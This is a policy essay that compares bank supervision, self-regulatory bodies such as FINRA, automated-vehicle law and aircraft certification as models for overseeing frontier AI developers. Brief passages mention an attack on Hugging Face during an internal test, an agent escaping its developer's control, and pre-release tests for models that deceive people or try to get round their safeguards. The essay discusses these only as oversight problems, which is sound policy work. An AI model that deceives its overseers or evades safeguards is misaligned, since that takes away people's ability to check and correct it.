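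In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. The exclusion is defensible up to a point, because a bank that tested a chatbot with a procedure meant for credit scores might produce a lot of paperwork and learn little. But the agencies only told banks to rely on their own risk management for such tools and promised a request for information "in the near future".

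The regulators also weakened the guidance for the models it does cover. Examiners will no longer criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The guidance was never binding law, but the prospect of criticism gave banks a reason to validate their models. The OCC had already weakened that incentive for banks with assets below $30 billion. Its examiners stopped giving those banks negative feedback solely over how often or how broadly they validated a model, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

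This was part of a wider retreat. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes proposals from the OCC and the FDIC to raise the threshold for issuing "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners send to a bank. All three agencies were losing experienced examiners at the time. The OCC and the FDIC chose rulemaking partly to make the changes harder for a later administration to reverse, so the limits on examiners may outlast any particular guidance on AI. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to undo the limits on examiners' powers because she thinks they leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

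Meanwhile, by June 2026, examiners were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, customer checks and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, the three agencies were asking what limits banks put on AI agents, whether anyone could reconstruct the agents' decisions, and how a bank would shut one down, as Khaleej Times reported in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

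On 4 November 2026, less than seven months after the exclusion, the OCC issued a framework for examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it groups 16 components under six headings, from a system's purpose to the bank's ability to recover if the system fails. Examiners can also sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 covers systems under human control that don't expose customer or financial data, and Tier 1 covers systems with a lot of autonomy that could harm customers or the bank's finances.

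The OCC's framework sorts AI systems more by what they are allowed to do than by how advanced they are. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can start customer transactions, which may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If the bank gives an agent access to more accounts, the risk rises even though the model is unchanged. Steptoe also notes the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a supplier can alter the model. The framework improves on the 2011 approach, but it is only advice to one agency's examiners and imposes no new duty on any bank.

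In 2023 the SEC, which regulates the securities markets, proposed a binding rule on predictive technology. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in which the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. One worry was that a trading app could use data on customers' behaviour to prompt them to trade more. The SEC defined the technology so widely that critics thought the rule would cover an ordinary spreadsheet. Under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal without adopting any part of it. Investors kept some protection because brokers and advisers still had their older duties to customers.

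### Examiners who stay with one company

Bank supervisors' main advantage is their close knowledge of the largest firms. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. The teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports, met executives regularly and asked how the bank had become comfortable with a decision. When an answer seemed inadequate, they examined the underlying data.

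The OCC tends to station its examiners in the offices of large banks, while British supervisors mostly do not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where much of what they check is physical. In finance, working on site matters less than having the legal right to see nearly everything and several years' experience of how one company operates.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for treating AI developers this way. It is harder for a company to prepare for an examiner who may ask for anything than for a standard test on a fixed date. There are also few frontier developers, so a dedicated team for each is affordable. The team could watch how a company uses a new model internally before any launch. Supervisors could ask for logs of what agents did, records of a model's written reasoning, and versions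 of the model without its safeguards. They could then repeat a safety test whose result surprised them. Wills would let them delay or undo a release, or order changes to it.

Access alone would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. A supervisor who read the agents' logs a week later would have learned of the attack only after the damage was done. Supervising that kind of test requires automatic alerts and someone with authority to stop the run, as well as people who know the company.

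Finance also has agreed measures of risk, such as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred, while frontier AI has no such measure of how safe a model is. This strengthens the argument for flexible supervision, since nobody can yet write good fixed rules, but it also leaves more to the supervisor's judgement. Supervisors exercise that judgement largely in private, which makes companies more willing to share sensitive information but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor was too lenient.

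Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, can happen because an examiner hopes for a better-paid job at a bank, or because years of meetings lead the examiner to see the bank's problems as its managers do. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the OCC could do more to guard against capture. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its own model showed that it had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, and the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had been slow to grasp how vulnerable the bank was and had not pressed hard enough for it to fix the problems they did find. This doesn't prove capture, since caution and slow procedure can produce the same result, but it does show that an agency can have wide access to a firm and still act too late.

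To keep examiners independent, bank supervisors can rotate them between firms at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job at a firm they supervised, and compare several firms on the same question so that an unusually lenient team stands out. Most of this would transfer to AI. Rotation would be the hardest to copy, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an examiner would soon have worked on all of them. The pay gap between supervisors and industry would probably be wider than in banking, since anyone able to question a frontier developer's engineers could expect a large offer from one.

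### British practice and the companies behind the banks

Britain relies on its existing regulators for AI, with some coordination from the centre. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued a statement on model risk, SS1/23, in 2023. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it covers much the same ground as the American guidance, SR 11-7. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover generative AI systems that produce text. The American definition is limited to quantitative estimates and fits such systems only awkwardly. The PRA didn't write its definition with chatbots in mind, however, and they are no easier to validate in Britain than in the United States.

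The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, has relied more on experiments. It opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016 and later added AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems in real market conditions with the regulator's support. Like the MHRA's AI Airlock, these schemes place no duty on firms that don't take part.

Parliament has also given the regulators some power over companies that are not financial firms. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and direct it to act. If enough banks came to depend on one AI model, the Treasury could designate its developer. The regulators' power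 would cover only the services the developer sells to the financial sector, so it would not extend to a dangerous model that no financial firm used.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has nevertheless criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. Supervisors have since become more insistent on at least recovery planning. According to the Khaleej Times report, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks for better recovery plans in October 2026 because they feared that advances in AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. A recovery plan limits the damage at a bank whichever model causes the trouble, but it leaves oversight of the model's developer to someone else.

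### Hassabis's proposal

In the United States, the leading proposal for overseeing developers directly is also modelled on financial regulation. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by stockbroking firms, that makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the SEC, a public regulator. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a similar body for frontier AI. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* argues that industry should provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power to test models on a large scale. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

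Any model that scored above the body's thresholds on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier model, wherever its developer was based, and models below the thresholds would be exempt. The developer would submit the model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Reviewers would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. In time they would write their own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Once the method was shown to work, models would have to pass before release in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

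This design is attractive because quarterly revision is far quicker than rulemaking. FINRA's own record with generative AI suggests that such a body can keep up, at least in its published guidance. Betancourt (2026), in *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance*, notes that FINRA gave the subject a general mention in one annual report and a full section, including coverage of agents, in the next. FINRA did this under its existing rules, which apply whatever technology a broker uses.

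The proposal for an AI version of FINRA quickly won support from people who seldom agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and usually an opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, and the new body would report to the SEC, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body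 working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

His critics objected to the voluntary start and to the industry's role. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs the safety research organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told the trade publication *CIO* that self-regulation could not work because the conflicts of interest were unavoidable.

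Hassabis's framework encourages good internal security, but it ties the review to release, so it would mostly miss internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Kahn points out that it could also miss a powerful model that a government builds for military use and never seeks permission to sell.

### What FINRA owes to securities law

FINRA can discipline brokers because Congress made membership hard to avoid. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges govern much of their own business, with the SEC able to step in. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. Most brokers must now belong to FINRA to do business, so expulsion can put a firm out of the industry.

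Every major American AI developer except xAI already belongs to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Lawfare it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The SEC could not easily supply these by supervising an AI body. Kahn notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, but Congress gave it that power for the securities business, which does not include training language models. After *Loper Bright*, a court would be unlikely to let the SEC extend the 1934 Act to AI developers. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could begin without Congress, but the compulsory stage would need a statute. The coordinated slowdown might need one too, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products would raise questions under competition law.

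FINRA's record as an enforcer is mixed. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG's count is not neutral, because its clients have an interest in finding fault with brokers, but Bennett had no such reason to criticise his former department.

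Reliance on industry money is already a concern at the FDA, and it could weaken an AI body even more. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can offend one without risking much of its budget. An AI body funded by half a dozen developers could lose much of its budget if one or two refused to pay, unless a statute made the fees compulsory.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects for a different reason. It argues that a successful AI FINRA would not stay private. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door in the hope that nobody would need it. In 1975, after failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and decisions. The courts have also favored more government control. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at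 a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Under the Constitution, Congress can let private bodies help regulate, but public officials must keep the final say over coercive decisions.

Anyone designing a self-regulatory body for AI therefore has to choose between speed and legal safety. If the body is only lightly supervised, a developer it bars from the market has a good case in court. Close supervision adds appeals and approvals, which cause the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The shift towards federal control continued on 20 November 2026, when the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trading database that FINRA and the exchanges run jointly. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC said that governance by 29 private owners had made the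 system hard to run, and its chairman complained that operating costs had grown to nearly $250 million a year.

Cato would split the job among several smaller bodies. The one for cybersecurity would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks would report to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would write and run the tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to fine a developer or block a model, or promptly review the decision before it took effect. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing, so that developers could not seek out the most lenient evaluator.

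This would draw on expertise that agencies already have, and it would deal with the constitutional problem better than a single body would. But a general-purpose model can be dangerous in several fields at once, and an agent that escapes its developer's control doesn't belong to any one field. CAISI would have much of the responsibility, and it was poorly prepared for that in the summer of 2026. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and according to Kahn, observers believed that CAISI had lost influence in the administration's internal struggles over AI policy.

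## Road transport: automated vehicles under old US law and a new British Act

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve them before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, writes those standards, investigates defects and can order a recall. The states license drivers and decide who may operate on their roads.

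This division worked while every vehicle had a human driver, because the federal government could regulate the vehicle and the states could regulate the driver. Automated driving software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. Federal standards for brakes and headlamps don't test whether the software gives way to a pedestrian, and the states designed their driving tests for people.

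Regulators classify automated vehicles on a scale from SAE, an engineering society. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives in some conditions, and the person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human help within set limits, such as one city, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. NHTSA calls Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems".

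### Steering wheels and the exemption cap

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) sets out two federal routes onto public roads. A company that installs an automated driving system in a vehicle that meets every existing standard needs no federal permission for the software. If the vehicle doesn't comply, for example because it lacks the manual controls that some standards assume, the company must find an exception or apply for an exemption. One ground for exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Established manufacturers may also test non-compliant vehicles that they agree not to sell.

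A company may therefore need permission to take out the steering wheel but not to add the software that makes the steering wheel unnecessary.

The law caps the main type of exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the cap was still in place after a House vote on automated vehicles in February 2026, and that a separate draft bill would raise it to 90,000. A company that wanted 50,000 purpose-built robotaxis would need 20 years under the present cap and about seven months under the proposed one.

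A cap is a reasonable way to limit harm while evidence is scarce, but this one applies only to vehicles of unusual design. A company can put any number of driverless cars that keep the standard controls on the road, however badly the software drives.

NHTSA has started to remove the obstacles by rulemaking. In March 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles without manual controls, and in September 2025 it announced three more rulemakings, on gear displays, windscreen clearing and lamps. These make it easier to build a vehicle without a driver's seat, but they set no minimum standard for how well the software must drive.

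### Crash reports under an old investigative power

NHTSA adapted mainly by making companies report crashes. Its existing early-warning rules were nearly useless for this purpose, as its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain. Manufacturers reported only quarterly, did not say which vehicles had automated systems, and could leave out a death unless somebody had alleged a defect.

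NHTSA used its existing powers instead of writing a new rule. The federal vehicle safety statute already let it demand reports from any person "by general or special order", and the agency treated automated driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", which the statute covers. On 29 June 2021 it served a Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The reporting duty applied to crashes that a company learned of ten days or more after being served. Congress granted the reporting power expressly, so it is fairly secure after *Loper Bright*.

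The order covers prototypes as well as vehicles on sale, so a company cannot avoid it by calling a drive on a public road a test. It applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, even if the system returned control to the driver one second before impact.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It sets two deadlines:

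- Five days after the company learns of the crash, if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, a crash after which a vehicle needed towing also counts.
- The 15th of the following month for less serious crashes at Levels 3 to 5. These include crashes with expected damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

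A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order has changed three times in four years. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The second took effect in May 2023 and made some changes that industry had asked for, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The third kept the basic structure but eased the duties, although some observers had expected repeal early in President Trump's second term, according to Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes because companies had to keep staff available every weekend, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

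The order is easy to amend, but the present version expires three years from April 2025. NHTSA must also get separate approval from the White House budget office, as the FDA would have had to for a larger Pre-Cert pilot. The last approval ran for three years from March 2023, and in May 2026 the agency was asking for it to be reinstated. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). That would make the duty more durable but harder to adjust.

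### What the reports can and cannot tell

The same notice names 106 reporting companies and gives an estimate of about 9,574 reports a year. These include 3,704 initial reports on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems; the rest are updates. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed many investigations.

Wiacek (2026), an agency analyst, examined 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025 in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Of the crashes involving passenger cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of those the other vehicle hit the automated one. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged. As companies removed safety drivers, the share of light-vehicle crashes involving cars without one rose from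 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so these figures, though they look reassuring, cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The first has 2 crashes per million miles and the second has 10, but someone who read only the public file would think the first was worse because it had five times as many crashes.

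The reports also depend on what a company can detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This difference matters most at Level 2, where private owners drive the cars and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential.

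IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by car insurers, tried to use the data to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. It discarded a quarter of the unique records because the vehicle was off the public road or under manual control, or because no crash had occurred. It then judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be less severe than those people usually report to the police. That left about 17 of every 100 unique records for the comparison. The institute wants standardised monthly mileage for each location, one record per crash and an end to the redaction of whole narratives.

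NHTSA declined to require mileage, independent verification or reports of near misses. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a scorecard, and says it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It also argues that verification would delay the first report. That is right, but a company could verify a report after filing it. The critics have a stronger case on mileage, because the agency can recognise an early warning more easily when it knows how many crashes to expect. Reports of near misses are also valuable, as in aviation's confidential reporting schemes, because they reveal a fault before it injures anybody. Legislators face the same choices when they require AI developers to report incidents.

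### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash promptly under the federal order, which still had its one-day deadline. But its first two reports left out the dragging, the part of the crash that most clearly pointed to a fault in the software. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports in September 2024, almost a year after the crash. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

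California acted faster. Its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the claim that it had withheld video of the dragging, but it had to take its driverless cars off California's roads immediately.

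The state could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to keep operating, whereas NHTSA had given no permission that it could withdraw. To force a recall, NHTSA would have had to establish a safety defect or a breach of a standard, and no standard covered what a driverless car should do with a person underneath it. The federal order still mattered because it made the omission punishable, even though no rule covered the driving itself.

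California had no authority over the cars Cruise ran in Arizona and Texas. Cruise chose to stop driverless operations there two days later, but another company could have continued.

### Congress since 2017

A federal statute could close that gap, and members of Congress have been trying to pass one since 2017. That year the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Representative Bob Latta tried again in 2021 without success.

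In January 2026 Latta and Representative Debbie Dingell released a new bipartisan draft. If enacted, it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill in February, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The bill passed by 12 votes to 11. The log in BillSponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the vote took place in a subcommittee, although some news reports called it a vote of the full committee.

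The bill would require federal safety standards by September 2027, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would also allow vehicles without steering wheels. A national data repository would replace the Standing General Order, and the January draft included quarterly mileage for commercial services, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). That would give researchers the figure they most want. But companies would have 10 days after learning of a crash, or 30 days after the crash itself, to report it, and states could not demand the same data directly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026).

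Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the hardest issue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* counts 34 states with laws on automated vehicles and argues that this patchwork of laws holds back deployment. The bill would bar states from prohibiting the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated driving systems "in whole or in part". Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that this assertion of federal authority is broad and unnecessary.

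The Cruise case supports part of the objection. A single national standard would spare manufacturers much duplicated work. But if courts read the ban to cover operating permits, states would lose the power used to take Cruise off the road within weeks. NHTSA would then need an equivalent power to suspend a fleet.

Legislation on driverless trucks has got further. On 22 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill with a section on driverless trucks, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). That article's title overstates the result, since only the committee had voted. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance standard. Manufacturers would then certify their own trucks through a "safety case", a documented argument that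 the system drives at least as safely as a person. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that the bill would not allow trucks to do anything new until that standard exists.

The existing highway programme was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the new bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

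### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The British government began in 2018 by asking the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the law on automated vehicles. They held three consultations and published 75 recommendations in January 2022. Parliament based the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely on their work.

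Under the Act, a vehicle cannot legally count as self-driving until the government authorises it. To be authorised, it must be able to drive safely and lawfully without a person watching the road. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which remains responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

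The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but must still respond to a request to take over. The regulator can fine the authorised entity or suspend its authorisation. The entity also commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, which is close to what Cruise admitted in the United States. The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate victims first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

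The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. Engineers are more likely to speak openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. Separate officials handle enforcement, so a company can still face penalties even if its staff cooperated.

Most of this scheme was not yet in force in 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but only its general provisions took effect that day, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025). The rest depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under a statute. The previous government had expected driverless cars in 2026, but a year after the Act passed, the next government moved the date to 2027, Moran reports in *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027* (2025). A call for evidence on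 the main rules ran from December 2025 to March 2026.

The Act measures safety against a "careful and competent" human driver, but regulators have yet to settle the central question of what that means in practice. Burges Salmon's *Accelerating automated vehicles the UK changes gear* says the safety principles could guide checks before authorisation, monitoring on the road and annual assessments of the whole fleet. Ministers must consult industry, road users and safety groups on the principles, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. This process gives the standard more legitimacy than agency guidance would have, but it may make every later revision slower.

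Ministers brought forward the permit scheme for automated passenger services and have been able to issue permits since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) noted that in July 2026 much of the wider framework still needed secondary legislation.

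### The two response lags

| Step | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a dedicated law begins | 2017 | 2018 |
| Dedicated statute passes | Not by mid-November 2026 | 20 May 2024 |
| First major regulatory step in force | Crash reporting, June 2021 | Permits for passenger services, 15 May 2026 |
| National test of how well the system drives | None | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

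The United States got a usable national rule about four years after legislative work began, while Britain took about eight. Britain's full scheme will have taken about nine years if it arrives on time, more than three of them after Parliament passed the Act. The American wait is shorter still if counted from October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the general public. NHTSA issued its order less than nine months later.

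But the two countries were producing different things. NHTSA quickly required companies to report crashes, which has given it several years of evidence from real roads. There is still no federal standard for how the vehicles drive. Britain will have such a standard, a company responsible for each vehicle, and a regulator that can withdraw permission, but it has had much less experience of driverless services to draw on when writing the rules.

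The lag also had opposite effects in the two countries. British law still expected a driver to remain in control, so driverless cars mostly stayed off the road while Parliament and ministers worked on the new law. This spared the public some risk but also denied them any benefit. In the United States, a compliant car needed no federal permission for its software, so fleets grew in the states that allowed them while Congress debated. AI developers have mostly worked under the American default, free to build and release a system until a rule stops them. Slow legislation on AI therefore leaves the public exposed to risk in the meantime, whereas the delay on British roads largely did not.

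## Aviation: delegated certification, the Boeing 737 MAX and AI in aircraft

American carmakers certify their own cars, but an aircraft manufacturer needs the government's approval before its airliner can carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can therefore block a new design before it enters service, a power NHTSA lacks. In practice, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

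### Who checks a new aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one. The company then carries out the analyses and test flights. The decision on whether this evidence satisfies a rule is called a finding of compliance, and the FAA can delegate it.

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft design can apply for an amended certificate. The FAA then concentrates on what has changed, and some of the unchanged parts can stay under older rules. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Amending a certificate saves repeated work but makes it easier to underestimate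 a change. The same is true when the FDA clears a medical device by comparing it with a predecessor.

The FAA delegates certification work because it doesn't have enough specialists. Few people understand a new flight-control system as well as the engineers who built it, and most of them work for the manufacturer. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the law permits this delegation, but that watchdogs had warned for years that the FAA supervised it poorly.

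Under Organization Designation Authorization, a company runs a unit whose members make findings for the FAA. Before Boeing joined the scheme in 2009, the FAA chose the individual engineers who did this work and dealt with them directly. Afterwards, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. When the MAX was under review, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Unlike resident bank examiners, who draw a government salary, Boeing's unit members depended on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

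### How MCAS changed during design

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, dropping the g-force condition and raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack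 sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Whether one sensor was enough depended on how dangerous a false alarm would be. Under the certification rules, a failure with "major" consequences should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion (10⁻⁹). Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. One sensor then just meets the limit for a major failure but misses the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If MCAS needed two independent sensors to agree, the chance of both being wrong in the same hour would be

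10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which meets even the stricter limit.

Boeing based its classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but House investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the agency.

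The FAA's flight-test staff knew that the MCAS software now operated at low speed, but key certification engineers and the group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. That group agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that pilots would almost never encounter it. Boeing had a commercial reason to understate the system's importance, because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, whom a jury later acquitted.

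### The crashes and the inquiries

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain's log entry did not mention the switches they had used. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, following another false sensor reading, and killed 157 people.

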